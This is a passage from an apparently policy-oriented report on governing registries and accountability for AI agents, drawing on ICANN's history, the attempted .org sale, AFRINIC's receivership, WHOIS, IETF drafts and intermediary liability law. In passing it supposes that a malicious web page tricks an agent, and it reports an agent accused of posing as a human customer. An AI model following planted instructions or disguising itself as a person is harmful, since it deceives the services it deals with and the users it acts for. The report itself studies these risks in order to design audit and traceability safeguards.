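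Later in 1998 the US government called for a private non-profit to take over the root list and for US control to end by 30 September 2000. ICANN, founded in California that autumn, did the work under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, and US control did not end until October 2016. The Internet Governance Project keynote describes ICANN's first 12 years as "a mess". In 2002 ICANN's president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it.

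ICANN also let internet users elect five directors in 2000, but it then abolished the publicly elected seats, as InternetNews' *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy* reports. One of the five, Karl Auerbach, had to sue ICANN to see its financial records.

While the contract lasted, ICANN was accountable to the department, which could have given the work to another organisation. But the department was part of one country's government. In 2005, after complaints from American conservative groups, it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, and ICANN rejected the application two years later.

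Before the contract ended, ICANN rewrote its bylaws to transfer the department's oversight role to a new body, the Empowered Community. Its five members represent address registries, country domain endings such as .pt, general domain endings such as .com, governments, and ordinary users. Under California law, the Empowered Community has the formal power to appoint and remove ICANN's directors, so it could ask a court to enforce its decisions. To use each power in the table, it needs the support of three or four of its five members, with no more than one objecting.

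| Power | Support needed | Use up to late 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 | No recorded use |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 3 | A petition in 2026 failed |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 | Used since 2017 |
| Remove the whole board | 4 | No recorded use |
| Ask the board to reconsider a decision | 3 | First petition in 2025 |
| Start an independent review | 3 | No recorded use |

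The members can also remove individual directors. At least three members must support removing any of the eight directors chosen by ICANN's Nominating Committee, while each of the other seven can be removed by the body that nominated them. There is no record of either happening.

ICANN's bylaws require a community-led review of its accountability every five years. The last one finished in 2020, and in May 2025 the board postponed the next one indefinitely. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, explains that volunteers were already spending much of their time on reviews, and that ICANN had not yet carried out all of the 2020 review's recommendations. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary users, accused the board of usurping the community's role and launched the first petition for community reconsideration.

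The dispute continued in May 2026, when the board approved a bylaw change that allows it to pause and reset such reviews. The committee petitioned to reject the change, and the other four members had seven days to join. ASO's *Follow-up notice to the RIR community* (2026) reports that the address registries' representatives asked their five regional communities for views, received none in support, and declined to join. No other member joined either, according to ICANN's *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, so the petition lapsed.

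The other members may have stayed silent because they agreed with the board. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice for Standard Bylaws Amendments* (2023) recorded no petitions when the board changed three articles of the bylaws that year. The existence of the powers may also make the board more careful. But seven days is very little time to consult volunteers on five continents, and the powers may not deter the board for long, since nobody has ever used them successfully.

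### Independent review

A person or company harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an independent review, in which arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. Companies have brought more than a dozen cases since 2008, and claimants have won several of them, at least in part. The first case was about the proposed .xxx domain. In 2010 the panel found that ICANN had not applied its policies neutrally, and the board approved the domain the following year. That ruling was only advisory, but the 2016 bylaws made later ones binding.

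A panel can find a breach but usually leaves the next decision to ICANN, which prolongs disputes. In 2016 Verisign, which runs .com, won the auction for .web through another company that bid on its behalf. Afilias, a losing bidder, asked a panel to cancel the result and award it .web. CircleID's *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias, Clears the Way for ICANN to Decide .web* (2021) reports that the panel refused in May 2021 and told ICANN's board to review the complaints about the auction. The board later ruled against Afilias's successor, which filed a second case in 2023. Domain Incite's *web hit by second ICANN complaint* estimated that the new case could add years to the delay.

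Cost also limits who can use the process. A small hotel, for example, could hardly afford to bring a case. According to ICANNWiki, each side normally pays its own lawyers, although ICANN pays the full cost of a case that the Empowered Community brings.

It can also be unclear who has the right to complain. In 2019 ICANN renewed the contracts for .org and .info and removed their limits on price increases. Namecheap, which sells domain names to the public, has challenged those contracts in two reviews. ICANN (2024) noted in response to the second, among other things, that Namecheap isn't a party to either contract. The same could be true of almost everyone who depends on a registry's prices.

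### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society, a non-profit, controls the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org. In November 2019, less than five months after the price limit ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

Charities and digital rights groups, including the Girl Scouts, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected. They feared that prices would rise, and that a company answering to investors would be quicker to suspend a charity's website when a government complained. A charity can't easily leave .org, because its supporters know its web and email addresses and thousands of other sites may link to its website.

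The Internet Society argued that the money would give it a secure endowment, so it would no longer depend on the income from one registry. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, but prices could still more than double at that rate (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

ICANN could stop the sale because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, could put pressure on ICANN because his office supervises the state's non-profits. He asked for documents in January 2020 and urged ICANN on 15 April to refuse consent, warning that his office would take whatever action was necessary. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April, objecting to the replacement of a non-profit with a company that had to serve investors and to the $360 million of debt the deal would place on the registry. The sale would have created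 "unacceptable uncertainty", according to Robertson in *ICANN votes down controversial .org sale proposal*.

The timing suggests that Becerra's letter mattered, though the board had already postponed its decision and might have refused anyway. The Empowered Community's formal powers played no part, because they cover ICANN's own assets, not the sale of a company it contracts with. A consent clause and a state regulator protected .org users, who were also numerous, sympathetic and well organised. Users of a smaller domain ending, or of an agent registry that few people have heard of, might not attract a regulator's attention. Governments outside the United States could object that an American official still had so much influence over a global resource three and a half years after the federal contract ended.

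### The breakdown of AFRINIC

AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, distributes internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean. Between 2013 and 2016 it issued 6,291,456 of the older, scarcer IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company that the businessman Lu Heng controls. At $30 each, they would be worth about $189 million.

In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take back Cloud Innovation's addresses. Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces this to a dispute over whether addresses issued in one region may serve networks in another. Cloud Innovation obtained a court order restoring its addresses and membership, then sued for damages. A court froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, according to Techweez's *Afrinet internet registry placed under receivership* (2023).

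AFRINIC reports that the registry also went more than three years without a chief executive or enough directors to make valid decisions. In September 2023, at Cloud Innovation's request, the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver, an official who takes charge of a company. ICANN (2023) lists his tasks as preserving AFRINIC, holding elections for a new board and getting a chief executive appointed. Staff kept the basic service running throughout, so African networks stayed connected to the internet.

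#### Two elections

The first election, in June 2025, failed. Days before the vote, ICANN asked the court to replace the committee that vetted candidates. Some of those challenging the arrangements feared that the committee's members had ties to Cloud Innovation, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil* (2025). The court found that ICANN had no standing. The receiver then suspended and annulled the election, according to ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025), and the court gave him until 30 September to hold another. In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC.

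Members elected a board that September, and on 8 October the receiver applied to end the receivership. Cloud Innovation objected and also challenged the directors' appointments. AFRINIC complains in a message to its members that the company has also opposed issuing addresses to new networks and creating a committee to review the bylaws. This is one litigant's account of the other, but it shows how many of the registry's ordinary activities have ended up in court.

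#### AFRINIC's present state

The receivership was still running in mid-November 2026. The board has chosen a chief executive, Mike Silber, who starts on 1 January 2027, but the board needed the receiver's consent to appoint him (AFRINIC, 2026). AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation are also disputing whether Cloud Innovation is legally a member of the company. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of June 2025, while the receiver has asked the Mauritian authorities to remove Cloud Innovation from the register.

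The court has not yet ruled on whether to dissolve AFRINIC. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* quotes an unnamed judge who expects the case to return in February 2027, though no published order sets that date. Some normal work has resumed. *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) describes a November meeting where network operators, regulators and others discussed address policy.

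Heng has a business to defend, but also argues on principle in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* that registries should keep accurate records and leave holders free to move and trade their addresses. The Internet Governance Project similarly warns that many proposals for reforming AFRINIC would restart the conflict by tightening control over where people use addresses. AFRINIC's supporters answer that a scarce regional supply should serve African networks.

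A company that faces losing millions of addresses needs to be able to go to court, whichever side is right about the policy, because its customers' connections depend on those addresses. AFRINIC's mistake was having no way to stop one such dispute from affecting its elections, its bank accounts and everyone else's service.

### New rules for address registries

The global rules on regional registries, which date from June 2001, set out how to recognise a new registry but contain no procedure for replacing one that fails. Representatives of the five regions have drafted new rules, and APNIC's *ASO AC delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026) reports that they delivered the draft to the registries' executive council in July 2026. The council still had to review it, so AFRINIC's crisis has run for five years under the old rules.

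Under the main changes summarised in NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3*, every registry would face an audit every five years. If an audit found serious problems, ICANN and the registries would first agree a plan to fix them. In an emergency, ICANN and two-thirds of the registries could bring in a temporary operator for up to 90 days, and a registry could also ask for one. Replacing a registry permanently would require a decision by ICANN and the support of two-thirds of the other four registries, which means at least three. Nobody could amend the rules while either procedure was under way.

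A registry's own members could also propose replacing it, but the second draft required 25% of them to sign the petition. Some commenters objected to this threshold. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) defends it as deliberately high and adds that a petition that fell just short could still persuade ICANN or the other registries to act.

The draft would help most with a sudden failure, such as a bankruptcy. A temporary operator could have kept AFRINIC's records available while its accounts were frozen, but 90 days is short compared with three years without a working board. The global rules also can't override Mauritian courts, which could order AFRINIC not to hand over its data.

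### Design choices for an agent registry

The .org sale and AFRINIC's collapse suggest five things for the founders of an agent registry to settle before anyone depends on it.

| Choice | What happened on the internet | A rule for an agent registry |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A California official helped protect .org users, while a Mauritian court froze AFRINIC's money | Choose a country with fast, independent courts and a regulator for non-profits |
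| Funding | One lawsuit could tie up AFRINIC's accounts | Charge many users small fees, and hold a year's costs in reserve in a second country |
| Appeal | ICANN's reviews can take years and cost too much for small firms | Decide urgent appeals within days, for a low fee, using people outside the registry |
| Removing leaders | AFRINIC had no board to hold an election, and ICANN's community has seldom used its powers | Set fixed terms, and name in advance who runs an election if the board can't |
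| Moving the function | The address registries had no agreed procedure for replacing AFRINIC | Copy the records daily to an independent holder, and appoint a backup operator |

Appeals are the hardest part to design. If a registry removes the hotel's agent by mistake just before a holiday weekend, a decision two years later is useless. But if the agent is stealing card numbers, leaving it listed during an appeal harms travellers. The registry could suspend a listing immediately when there is evidence of theft, and otherwise keep it visible with a warning until an outside reviewer decides the appeal.

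Moving the function is easier, because ICANN has already done it for domain endings. It requires the companies that run many of these endings to deposit copies of their records with an independent holder, and it keeps backup operators ready. In 2017 it had one of these backups, the British registry Nominet, take over .wed, an ending for wedding websites, after the original operator failed. The .wed names kept working. An agent registry would also have to hand over the keys it uses to sign its records, or agents would reject the new operator's answers.

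The backup operator also needs some legal authority. Every deployer's contract with the registry could allow the backup to take over if the registry misses a defined number of days of service. Because the registry would have consented in advance, a court would be less likely to block the transfer, though it still could.

### Who is building agent registries

Several groups are building registries for agents and their tools. The MCP project runs an official registry of MCP servers. GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, is developing an Agent Name Service that links each agent to a domain name. AGNTCY, which Cisco began and the Linux Foundation now hosts, spreads its directory across many servers. NANDA, which started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is working on an index that lets separate registries find one another's agents.

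The MCP registry has one of the five safeguards in a useful form. It publishes its listings through an open interface, so other directories can copy them, and much of the list would survive if the registry closed. It also ties a server's name to a domain name or GitHub account that the publisher controls, which makes impersonation harder. Its safeguard for removing leaders is weak because the project's two lead maintainers serve for life. Under its early moderation policy, publishers had to dispute a removal on the project's GitHub page, which meant appealing to the people who had made the decision. The Linux Foundation gives the registry an established legal home in the United States, but the companies that pay the AAIF the most hold nearly all of its votes.

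#### DAWN

The IETF's DAWN group is writing a standard for discovering agents and won't run a registry. Akhavain, Moussa and King (2026) argue in *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities* that discovery now depends on proprietary directories or on people entering details by hand, which splits agents into separate ecosystems. Staff of Huawei and China Mobile presented the problem and the use cases at a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, according to the agenda in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026). Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the meeting ended without a charter, even though supporters had written 12 drafts. The IETF approved a narrower charter three months later.

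Under the IETF charter, organisations can publish their own discovery information, and the group will consider building on the domain name system. If it does, the traveller's agent could look up the hotel chain's domain name and find a record of the chain's booking agent. No new central registry would have to approve that record. The chain would still depend on the company that runs its domain ending, and ultimately on ICANN, but it would also be covered by their backup operators and review procedures. ICANN's bylaws bar it from judging what the agent does, so a dishonest agent could keep its name.

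The charter also lets a lookup lead to a catalogue of agents, but it sets no conditions for whoever runs the catalogue. An operator could therefore follow the standard fully and still have no appeals procedure, no term limits for its leaders and no backup. If the group wants these safeguards, it could add a field to each record that names the catalogue's operator and its appeals procedure, so that agents could avoid catalogues with no appeals procedure.

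### Should there be many registries?

Competition seems the obvious remedy when a registry's power comes from being the only one. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, argues that when agents depend on central registries for their identity, a few gatekeepers decide which agents can operate. He prefers credentials that an agent carries from one service to another. His example is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, in which Amazon accused Perplexity's shopping agent of posing as a human customer. Chaffer accepts that agents must identify themselves and that a platform may decide where they can act, but he wants users to decide whom the agents represent.

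Competing registries would also let the hotel switch if one of them treated it unfairly. African networks could not switch when AFRINIC broke down, because the address system gives each region a single registry. The new draft keeps the rule that regions may not overlap.

The first drawback is inconvenience. The hotel might have to register ten times and correct ten entries whenever it changed its software, and the traveller's agent would have to search all ten to be sure of finding it.

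The second drawback is weaker security. If agents trust all ten registries equally, an attacker has to fool only one, much as the break-in at DigiNotar endangered websites that had never bought its certificates. If each registry independently has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A single registry would have only the 1% risk, but its failure could affect every agent at once. Dishonest operators would also look for the registry with the weakest checks, and a registry that removed them would lose their fees to a rival.

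The domain name system gets some of the benefits of both. It has one root list, but hundreds of companies compete to sell names, and customers can usually move a name from one seller to another. Agents could use domain names for identity and leave searching and ranking to competing directories. A hotel unhappy with one directory could then join another under the same name, though it would lose its reviews and its place in the ranking unless the first directory were required to let it transfer them.

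## Tracing an action to a responsible person

A domain name can lead the traveller's agent to the hotel's agent. If the booking goes wrong, the traveller also needs to know which company's agent made the mistake and who is responsible for it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers this need perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

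### Five questions about an action

| Question | What firms need to record |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The software, the running copy of it, and proof that the copy held the right secret key |
| For whom? | The principal, or a code that stands for the principal |
| With what permission? | The limits, their expiry time and every change to them |
| Through which other services? | A trace number shared by the whole task, and a pointer from each step to the one before |
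| Who answers for it afterwards? | The legal name of a person or company, an address for claims, and the dates of responsibility |

The first question has two parts because many copies of the same software may be running at once. The investigator needs to know the software version if an update made every copy ignore budgets, and which copy acted if a malicious web page tricked one of them.

An agent's permissions can change during a task, so the log needs to record each change. Suppose the hotel's agent sells a room for €200 more than the limit at 14:01, and the traveller approves the extra €200 at 14:02. If the log kept only the final limit, the sale would appear to have been authorised at 14:01. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore proposes recording the old limit, the new limit, the cause of the change and the person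 responsible.

### A wrong booking

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to spend no more than €900 and to book only a room she can cancel. The agent buys a flight for €260, which leaves €640 for the hotel. It passes the hotel search to a booking agency's agent, which orders a room from the hotel's agent. The traveller ends up with a non-refundable suite for €840.

| Firm | What its log must contain |
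|---|---|
| Deployer of the traveller's agent | Her instruction in her own words, any later approvals, and the limits sent to the agency |
| Booking agency | The limits it received and the order it sent to the hotel |
| Hotel | The order as it arrived, and the room and terms it sold |
| Payment service | The amount, the time and the permission it checked |

An investigator can follow the condition "refundable, at most €640" from one log to the next. If it is missing from the request to the agency, the traveller's own agent made the mistake. If it reached the agency but is missing from the order the hotel received, the agency's agent dropped it. If it reached the hotel, the hotel's agent sold the wrong room. The payment service may share the blame if the permission it checked had a €640 limit.

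Even if the agency kept no log, the inquiry can still succeed if the traveller's agent has a signed receipt for its request and the hotel kept the order as it arrived, because the condition must have disappeared between the two. But if the hotel recorded only the final sale, no record of the agency's order exists, so the agency and the hotel can blame each other and nobody can prove either wrong.

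Long chains make such gaps likely. If firms keep a usable record of 95% of handovers, a chain with five handovers has a complete trail only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). If the firms on both sides of each handover keep records at that rate and their gaps are independent, both records are missing for only 0.25% of handovers, and the chance of a complete trail rises to almost 99%.

A firm could also rewrite its log after a complaint. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two protections. Attestation gives each record evidence of what software was running when the record was made. A transparency log, run by an outside operator, stores a fingerprint of each record, much as public logs do for website certificates. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that neither protection helps if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

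### WHOIS and the owners of domain names

WHOIS was the internet's main attempt to make owners traceable. It began in 1982 as a directory of ARPANET users and became the public directory of domain name holders. ICANN's contracts required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to publish each holder's name and postal address, along with email addresses and telephone numbers for the people managing the name. Anyone could look these up without giving a reason. Police and security researchers relied on the directory, but spammers and stalkers could use it too.

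#### Inaccurate records

Registrars seldom checked the contact details their customers entered. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 5% of .com, .net and .org names had obviously false details. A 2010 study for ICANN checked a sample of about 1,400 names much more strictly and found that only 23% of the records were fully accurate. Many of the other 77% had minor faults, which don't show that the holder was hiding.

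ICANN's 2013 contract required registrars to verify a domain holder's email address or telephone number. This shows that somebody will receive a message, but not who that person is. Holders could also pay a proxy service to list its details in the directory instead of theirs.

#### What changed in 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and exposed registrars to large fines for publishing personal data without a legal basis. Eight days earlier, ICANN had adopted emergency rules that let registrars hide most of this data. Many registrars hid the details of customers worldwide, including companies, although the GDPR protects only people. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that WHOIS did not identify the holders of 86.5% of domain names, counting those registered through proxy services, up from 24% before the change.

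#### How requests work now

Anyone can still see which registrar manages a domain name, and can usually contact the holder through a web form or a masked email address. Someone who wants to know who the holder is must write to the registrar and explain their legal right to the information or legitimate interest in it. Under the ICANN policy in force since August 2025, the registrar must acknowledge a proper request within two business days and normally answer it within 30 days. The registrar weighs the request against the holder's privacy and may refuse. Courts and police can compel disclosure where national law allows.

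Since November 2023, ICANN has offered a free portal that forwards requests for domain holders' details to participating registrars, but each registrar decides whether to disclose them. If the holder uses a proxy service, a successful request may reveal only the name of that service. An EU directive adopted in 2022 goes further than ICANN's policy by requiring member states to make registrars verify holders' details and answer legitimate requests within 72 hours.

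The open version of WHOIS exposed honest people, while dishonest ones entered false names. The closed version protects privacy better, but it relies on registrars that gain little from answering a stranger's request and may not know who their customers are. An agent scheme would do better than either if it verified identities at the start, kept them private, and gave someone other than the seller the power to order disclosure by a deadline.

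### What engineers are standardising

#### Web Bot Auth

The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth group in October 2025 so that automated visitors could prove to a website which company or product they belong to. Websites currently rely on lists of known network addresses, the name a visitor's software reports, or shared keys. These methods are hard to manage at scale, and the reported name is easy to fake. The group is instead designing cryptographic proof for visitors such as search crawlers, web archivers and AI agents acting for people.

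Under the charter in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the working group's method could prove which company operates a traveller's agent when it reads a hotel's website, but the group won't authenticate the traveller. Direct exchanges between her agent and the hotel's agent are outside the group's scope. The group also won't track the reputation of automated visitors, so a visitor with a valid signature may still be dishonest.

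#### Authenticating agents with existing tools

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards to cover more of the chain. One of these is workload identity, which gives a running program an identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a secret key.

Another is OAuth, the system behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The traveller signs in on the airline's own page and approves her agent's request. The airline's system then issues an access token, a digital pass that has set permissions and usually expires soon. The agent never sees her password. The token identifies the agent and the traveller in separate fields, so the airline can answer the first three questions for its own part of the trip.

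Under the draft, the approval has to go through the system that issues the tokens, which creates a record outside the agent's control. Tapping "yes" in the agent's own app isn't enough.

The draft also sets a minimum for audit logs:

- the agent's identifier, and the person or system it acts for;
- the tool or data it tried to use, what it asked to do, and whether the system allowed it;
- the time, and a number that links related entries;
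- any risk assessment that affected the decision;
- any withdrawal of permission, and the reason.

The list has no entry for the legally responsible company, and each organisation decides how long to keep its logs. The draft has some support among companies that would use it, since its six authors include staff from Okta, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identity for software, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with its own document by September 2026. Adoption means the group agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

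#### The proposed AUDIT group

Access tokens mostly record what one service allowed. In May 2026 Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed an IETF group called AUDIT to link such records across companies. The group would define common record formats and ways to carry trace numbers in existing protocols. It would not write auditing policies or compliance rules, so it would not decide who must keep records or for how long.

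Two engineers raised practical problems with the proposal. Thomas Fossati, in a comment quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), saw a lot of overlap with existing IETF groups. Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one link uses cookies or an older kind of key instead of OAuth. In the Lisbon trip, for example, if a software supplier gave 40 hotels the same key for ordering drivers, the transport service's log might not show which hotel sent a driver to the airport for a cancelled trip.

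The IETF declined Kühlewind's (2026) request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for an exploratory meeting in July, but held one in San Francisco in November. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, including half an hour to discuss the scope and charter and ten minutes to ask participants questions. It is unclear how they answered or whether the IESG will charter a group.

### Credentials expire, but responsibility must not

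None of this work settles who is accountable for an agent after its credentials expire, a question Naveed Ihsanullah raised at the agentproto meeting. According to the IETF minutes, he argued that auditing is worth building only if people can establish who was responsible for an agent's actions.

Credentials are short-lived, expiring after an hour for example, so that a thief who copies one can't use it the next day. Kasselman and colleagues require an agent's identifier to stay the same only while that software identity exists, which could be two minutes for an agent that books one room. But the driver who waited at the airport may not complain until six weeks later, and by then the hotel may have changed owners or gone bankrupt.

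The solution is to keep a separate ownership record that names the person or company responsible for the agent, gives an address for claims, and shows when that responsibility began and ended. If the hotel is sold, the seller's entry would get an end date and stay on file, and the buyer would get a new entry. An investigator could then find out who was responsible when the booking was made, much as police can look up who owned a car on the day of an accident.

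Older evidence would remain usable after a credential expires, because a timestamp from an outside log can show that the credential was valid when the agent used it. A domain name alone can't serve as the ownership record, because someone else can register the name after it lapses.

Someone other than the deployer has to hold a copy of the record, or it could disappear along with the company. At the same meeting, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the proposed framework would cover ownership for legal liability, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The technical groups have not yet taken this on.

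### Tying agents to accountable people

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identity binding, which involves verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare this to car registration, which connects a licence plate to a driver.

The person's identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. Similarly, internet providers already disclose customers' details in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the hotel might learn only that the traveller's agent acts for a real person, without learning who.

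An agent can also be linked to several parties. If an employee's agent books a trip, the employee, the manager who reviewed the booking and the employer could all bear some responsibility. An insurer could also agree to answer for some of the agent's actions. Existing logins don't cover all these relationships. Banks verify their customers, but many online services have only an account name, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between agents.

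Some businesses would adopt identity binding without a legal requirement. Ride-sharing apps already check drivers' identities, which reassures passengers. Streaming services also have a reason to check accounts, because one person fraudulently obtained more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify by generating songs automatically and streaming them through fake accounts. Businesses have less incentive when the harm falls on third parties, which is one reason some people want the law to require traceability.

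Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request an identity from the intermediary, and under what conditions. ICANN spent years on the same question for WHOIS, and its current approach still leaves most decisions to individual registrars.

### Privacy, cost and exclusion

#### Privacy

Identifying agents could help companies track the agents' users. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks her agent to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is hiding from her employer. Her browsing history might show only that she visited airline websites, but her instructions to the agent would reveal her health, budget and plans. If every service saw the same identifier for her agent, companies could combine what they knew about her.

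Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission without knowing who granted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to limit what each company learns. Each service could see a different identifier for the same agent. Companies could encrypt the trace number so that only an auditor could read it. Public logs could hold a fingerprint of a conversation instead of its text, though the fingerprint would still reveal that something happened at a certain time.

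These protections also make the trail more fragile. For instance, the deployer of the traveller's agent could replace her details with a random code before contacting the booking agency, and keep the only list that connects the two. If it lost that list, an investigator could not trace the code back to her. An independent copy of the list would reduce this risk but give hackers another target.

#### Cost

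Small firms may object to the cost of keeping these records, which comes mainly from adapting old booking systems, protecting sensitive logs and paying staff to handle requests. If each booking produced 20 records of 2 kilobytes each, a million bookings would take up 40 gigabytes, which costs about a dollar a month to store at typical cloud prices. The IETF charter for Web Bot Auth acknowledges that authentication can also burden both websites and the operators of automated visitors.

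Record-keeping requirements can depend on what is at stake. An agent that only reads a hotel's public web page may need no record, while one that spends €840 should leave a full record. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly reserve attestation and outside logging mainly for important records. Booking software could keep the records for small hotels, though its supplier would then see their business in detail.

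#### Exclusion

Websites that admit only agents with verified owners could shut out people without official documents, volunteers who archive the web, and hobbyists running agents on their own machines. Chan and colleagues also warn that reducing anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and they accept that identity binding won't suit every use.

One answer is to let people choose among several intermediaries and to accept guarantees other than a named owner. A hobbyist's agent could pay a deposit before making a booking, or an insurer could vouch for it. But deposits favour people with money, and insurers may refuse unusual customers, so websites should let agents without credentials read ordinary pages.

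#### Disclosure on legal request

Keeping identities sealed until a court or another authorised body asks for them would meet much of the privacy objection. This works reasonably well for serious fraud, where police can obtain an order. But a driver who has lost a €40 fare would spend more on a court case than he could recover, especially if the other party is abroad.

A simpler first step would work like the web form for contacting domain holders. The intermediary could forward the driver's claim to whoever answers for the agent without revealing that party's name. If the party paid, it could stay anonymous. If it ignored the claim for, say, 14 days, an independent reviewer could decide whether to release its identity. The intermediary would need a verified contact address, which WHOIS often failed to provide.

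A legal request can also be abusive. A government might demand the name of someone whose agent collected documents about official corruption, and local law might require the intermediary to comply. Dividing identity records among intermediaries in several countries would limit how many people one government could identify, but it would also slow honest cross-border investigations.

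## Deciding when intermediaries are liable

Identifying the company that deployed an agent doesn't help the driver in Lisbon if that company is bankrupt or too far away to sue. He could try to recover his fare from an intermediary, a party that carries, hosts, lists or connects what others do. The cloud company that hosted the hotel's agent is easy to find and can afford to pay. For three decades, internet law has mostly protected such companies from claims over what their customers do, but the conditions for protection vary widely.

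### Immunity for other people's speech

A 1995 American court ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate, because a service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed. Congress ended that risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, which contains the section's text, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service doesn't have to act on complaints to keep this protection, but it isn't protected for material that it helped to create. The protection also doesn't cover several kinds of cases, including federal prosecutions, intellectual property claims and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking cases.

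Section 230 can leave victims with nobody to sue. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received a flood of threats and complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints. According to Zeran, AOL's records were too poor to identify the poster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that Meta is using the same defence to seek dismissal of a newer case over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces.

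American services that host other people's posts, reviews and videos grew enormously after Section 230 passed in 1996, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *intermediary liability* archive that European rules and court decisions have held back Europe's own services. But Europe also had less venture capital and many separate languages, and it has limited hosts' liability since 2000.

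#### Section 230 in 2026

Defenders of Section 230 value it mainly for ending weak cases early, before legal costs mount. Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, quotes a judge's warning that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, weakened this benefit by ruling that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid a lawsuit (FindLaw, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A company that fails to get a case dismissed must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that this will hurt small services as well as large ones. But trial judges can still dismiss claims under Section 230, and the judge in this litigation had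 already dismissed some.

Plaintiffs have also avoided the shield by suing over a product's design. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a young woman $6 million. Her lawyers blamed her addiction to social media on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than on users' posts, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Massachusetts' highest court let a similar case proceed in April, as Mondaq's *In Massachusetts Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports.

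Some members of Congress want to abolish the shield. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal it two years after becoming law, and Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* describes a House bill that would end it after 31 December 2026. Both bills went to committee in December 2025. Even after repeal, a victim would have to show that a company had broken some other law, so companies would not be liable for everything their users do.

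### Removal after notice

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so Congress wrote a separate rule for it in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a host owes no damages for a customer's infringing file if it didn't know of the infringement, or removed the file promptly once it did, and didn't profit directly from infringement that it had the right and ability to control. The host must also register a contact for complaints, remove material after a valid notice, and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. If the customer sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant goes to court.

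This arrangement encourages hosts to remove too much. Suppose a customer pays a host €240 a year, and someone complains about one of the customer's files. If 1% of such complaints are valid and ignoring a valid one costs the host €50,000, keeping the file online costs €500 on average. Paying a lawyer €300 to investigate would also cost more than the customer pays in a year. The host therefore saves money by removing the file, even though the complaint is probably invalid.

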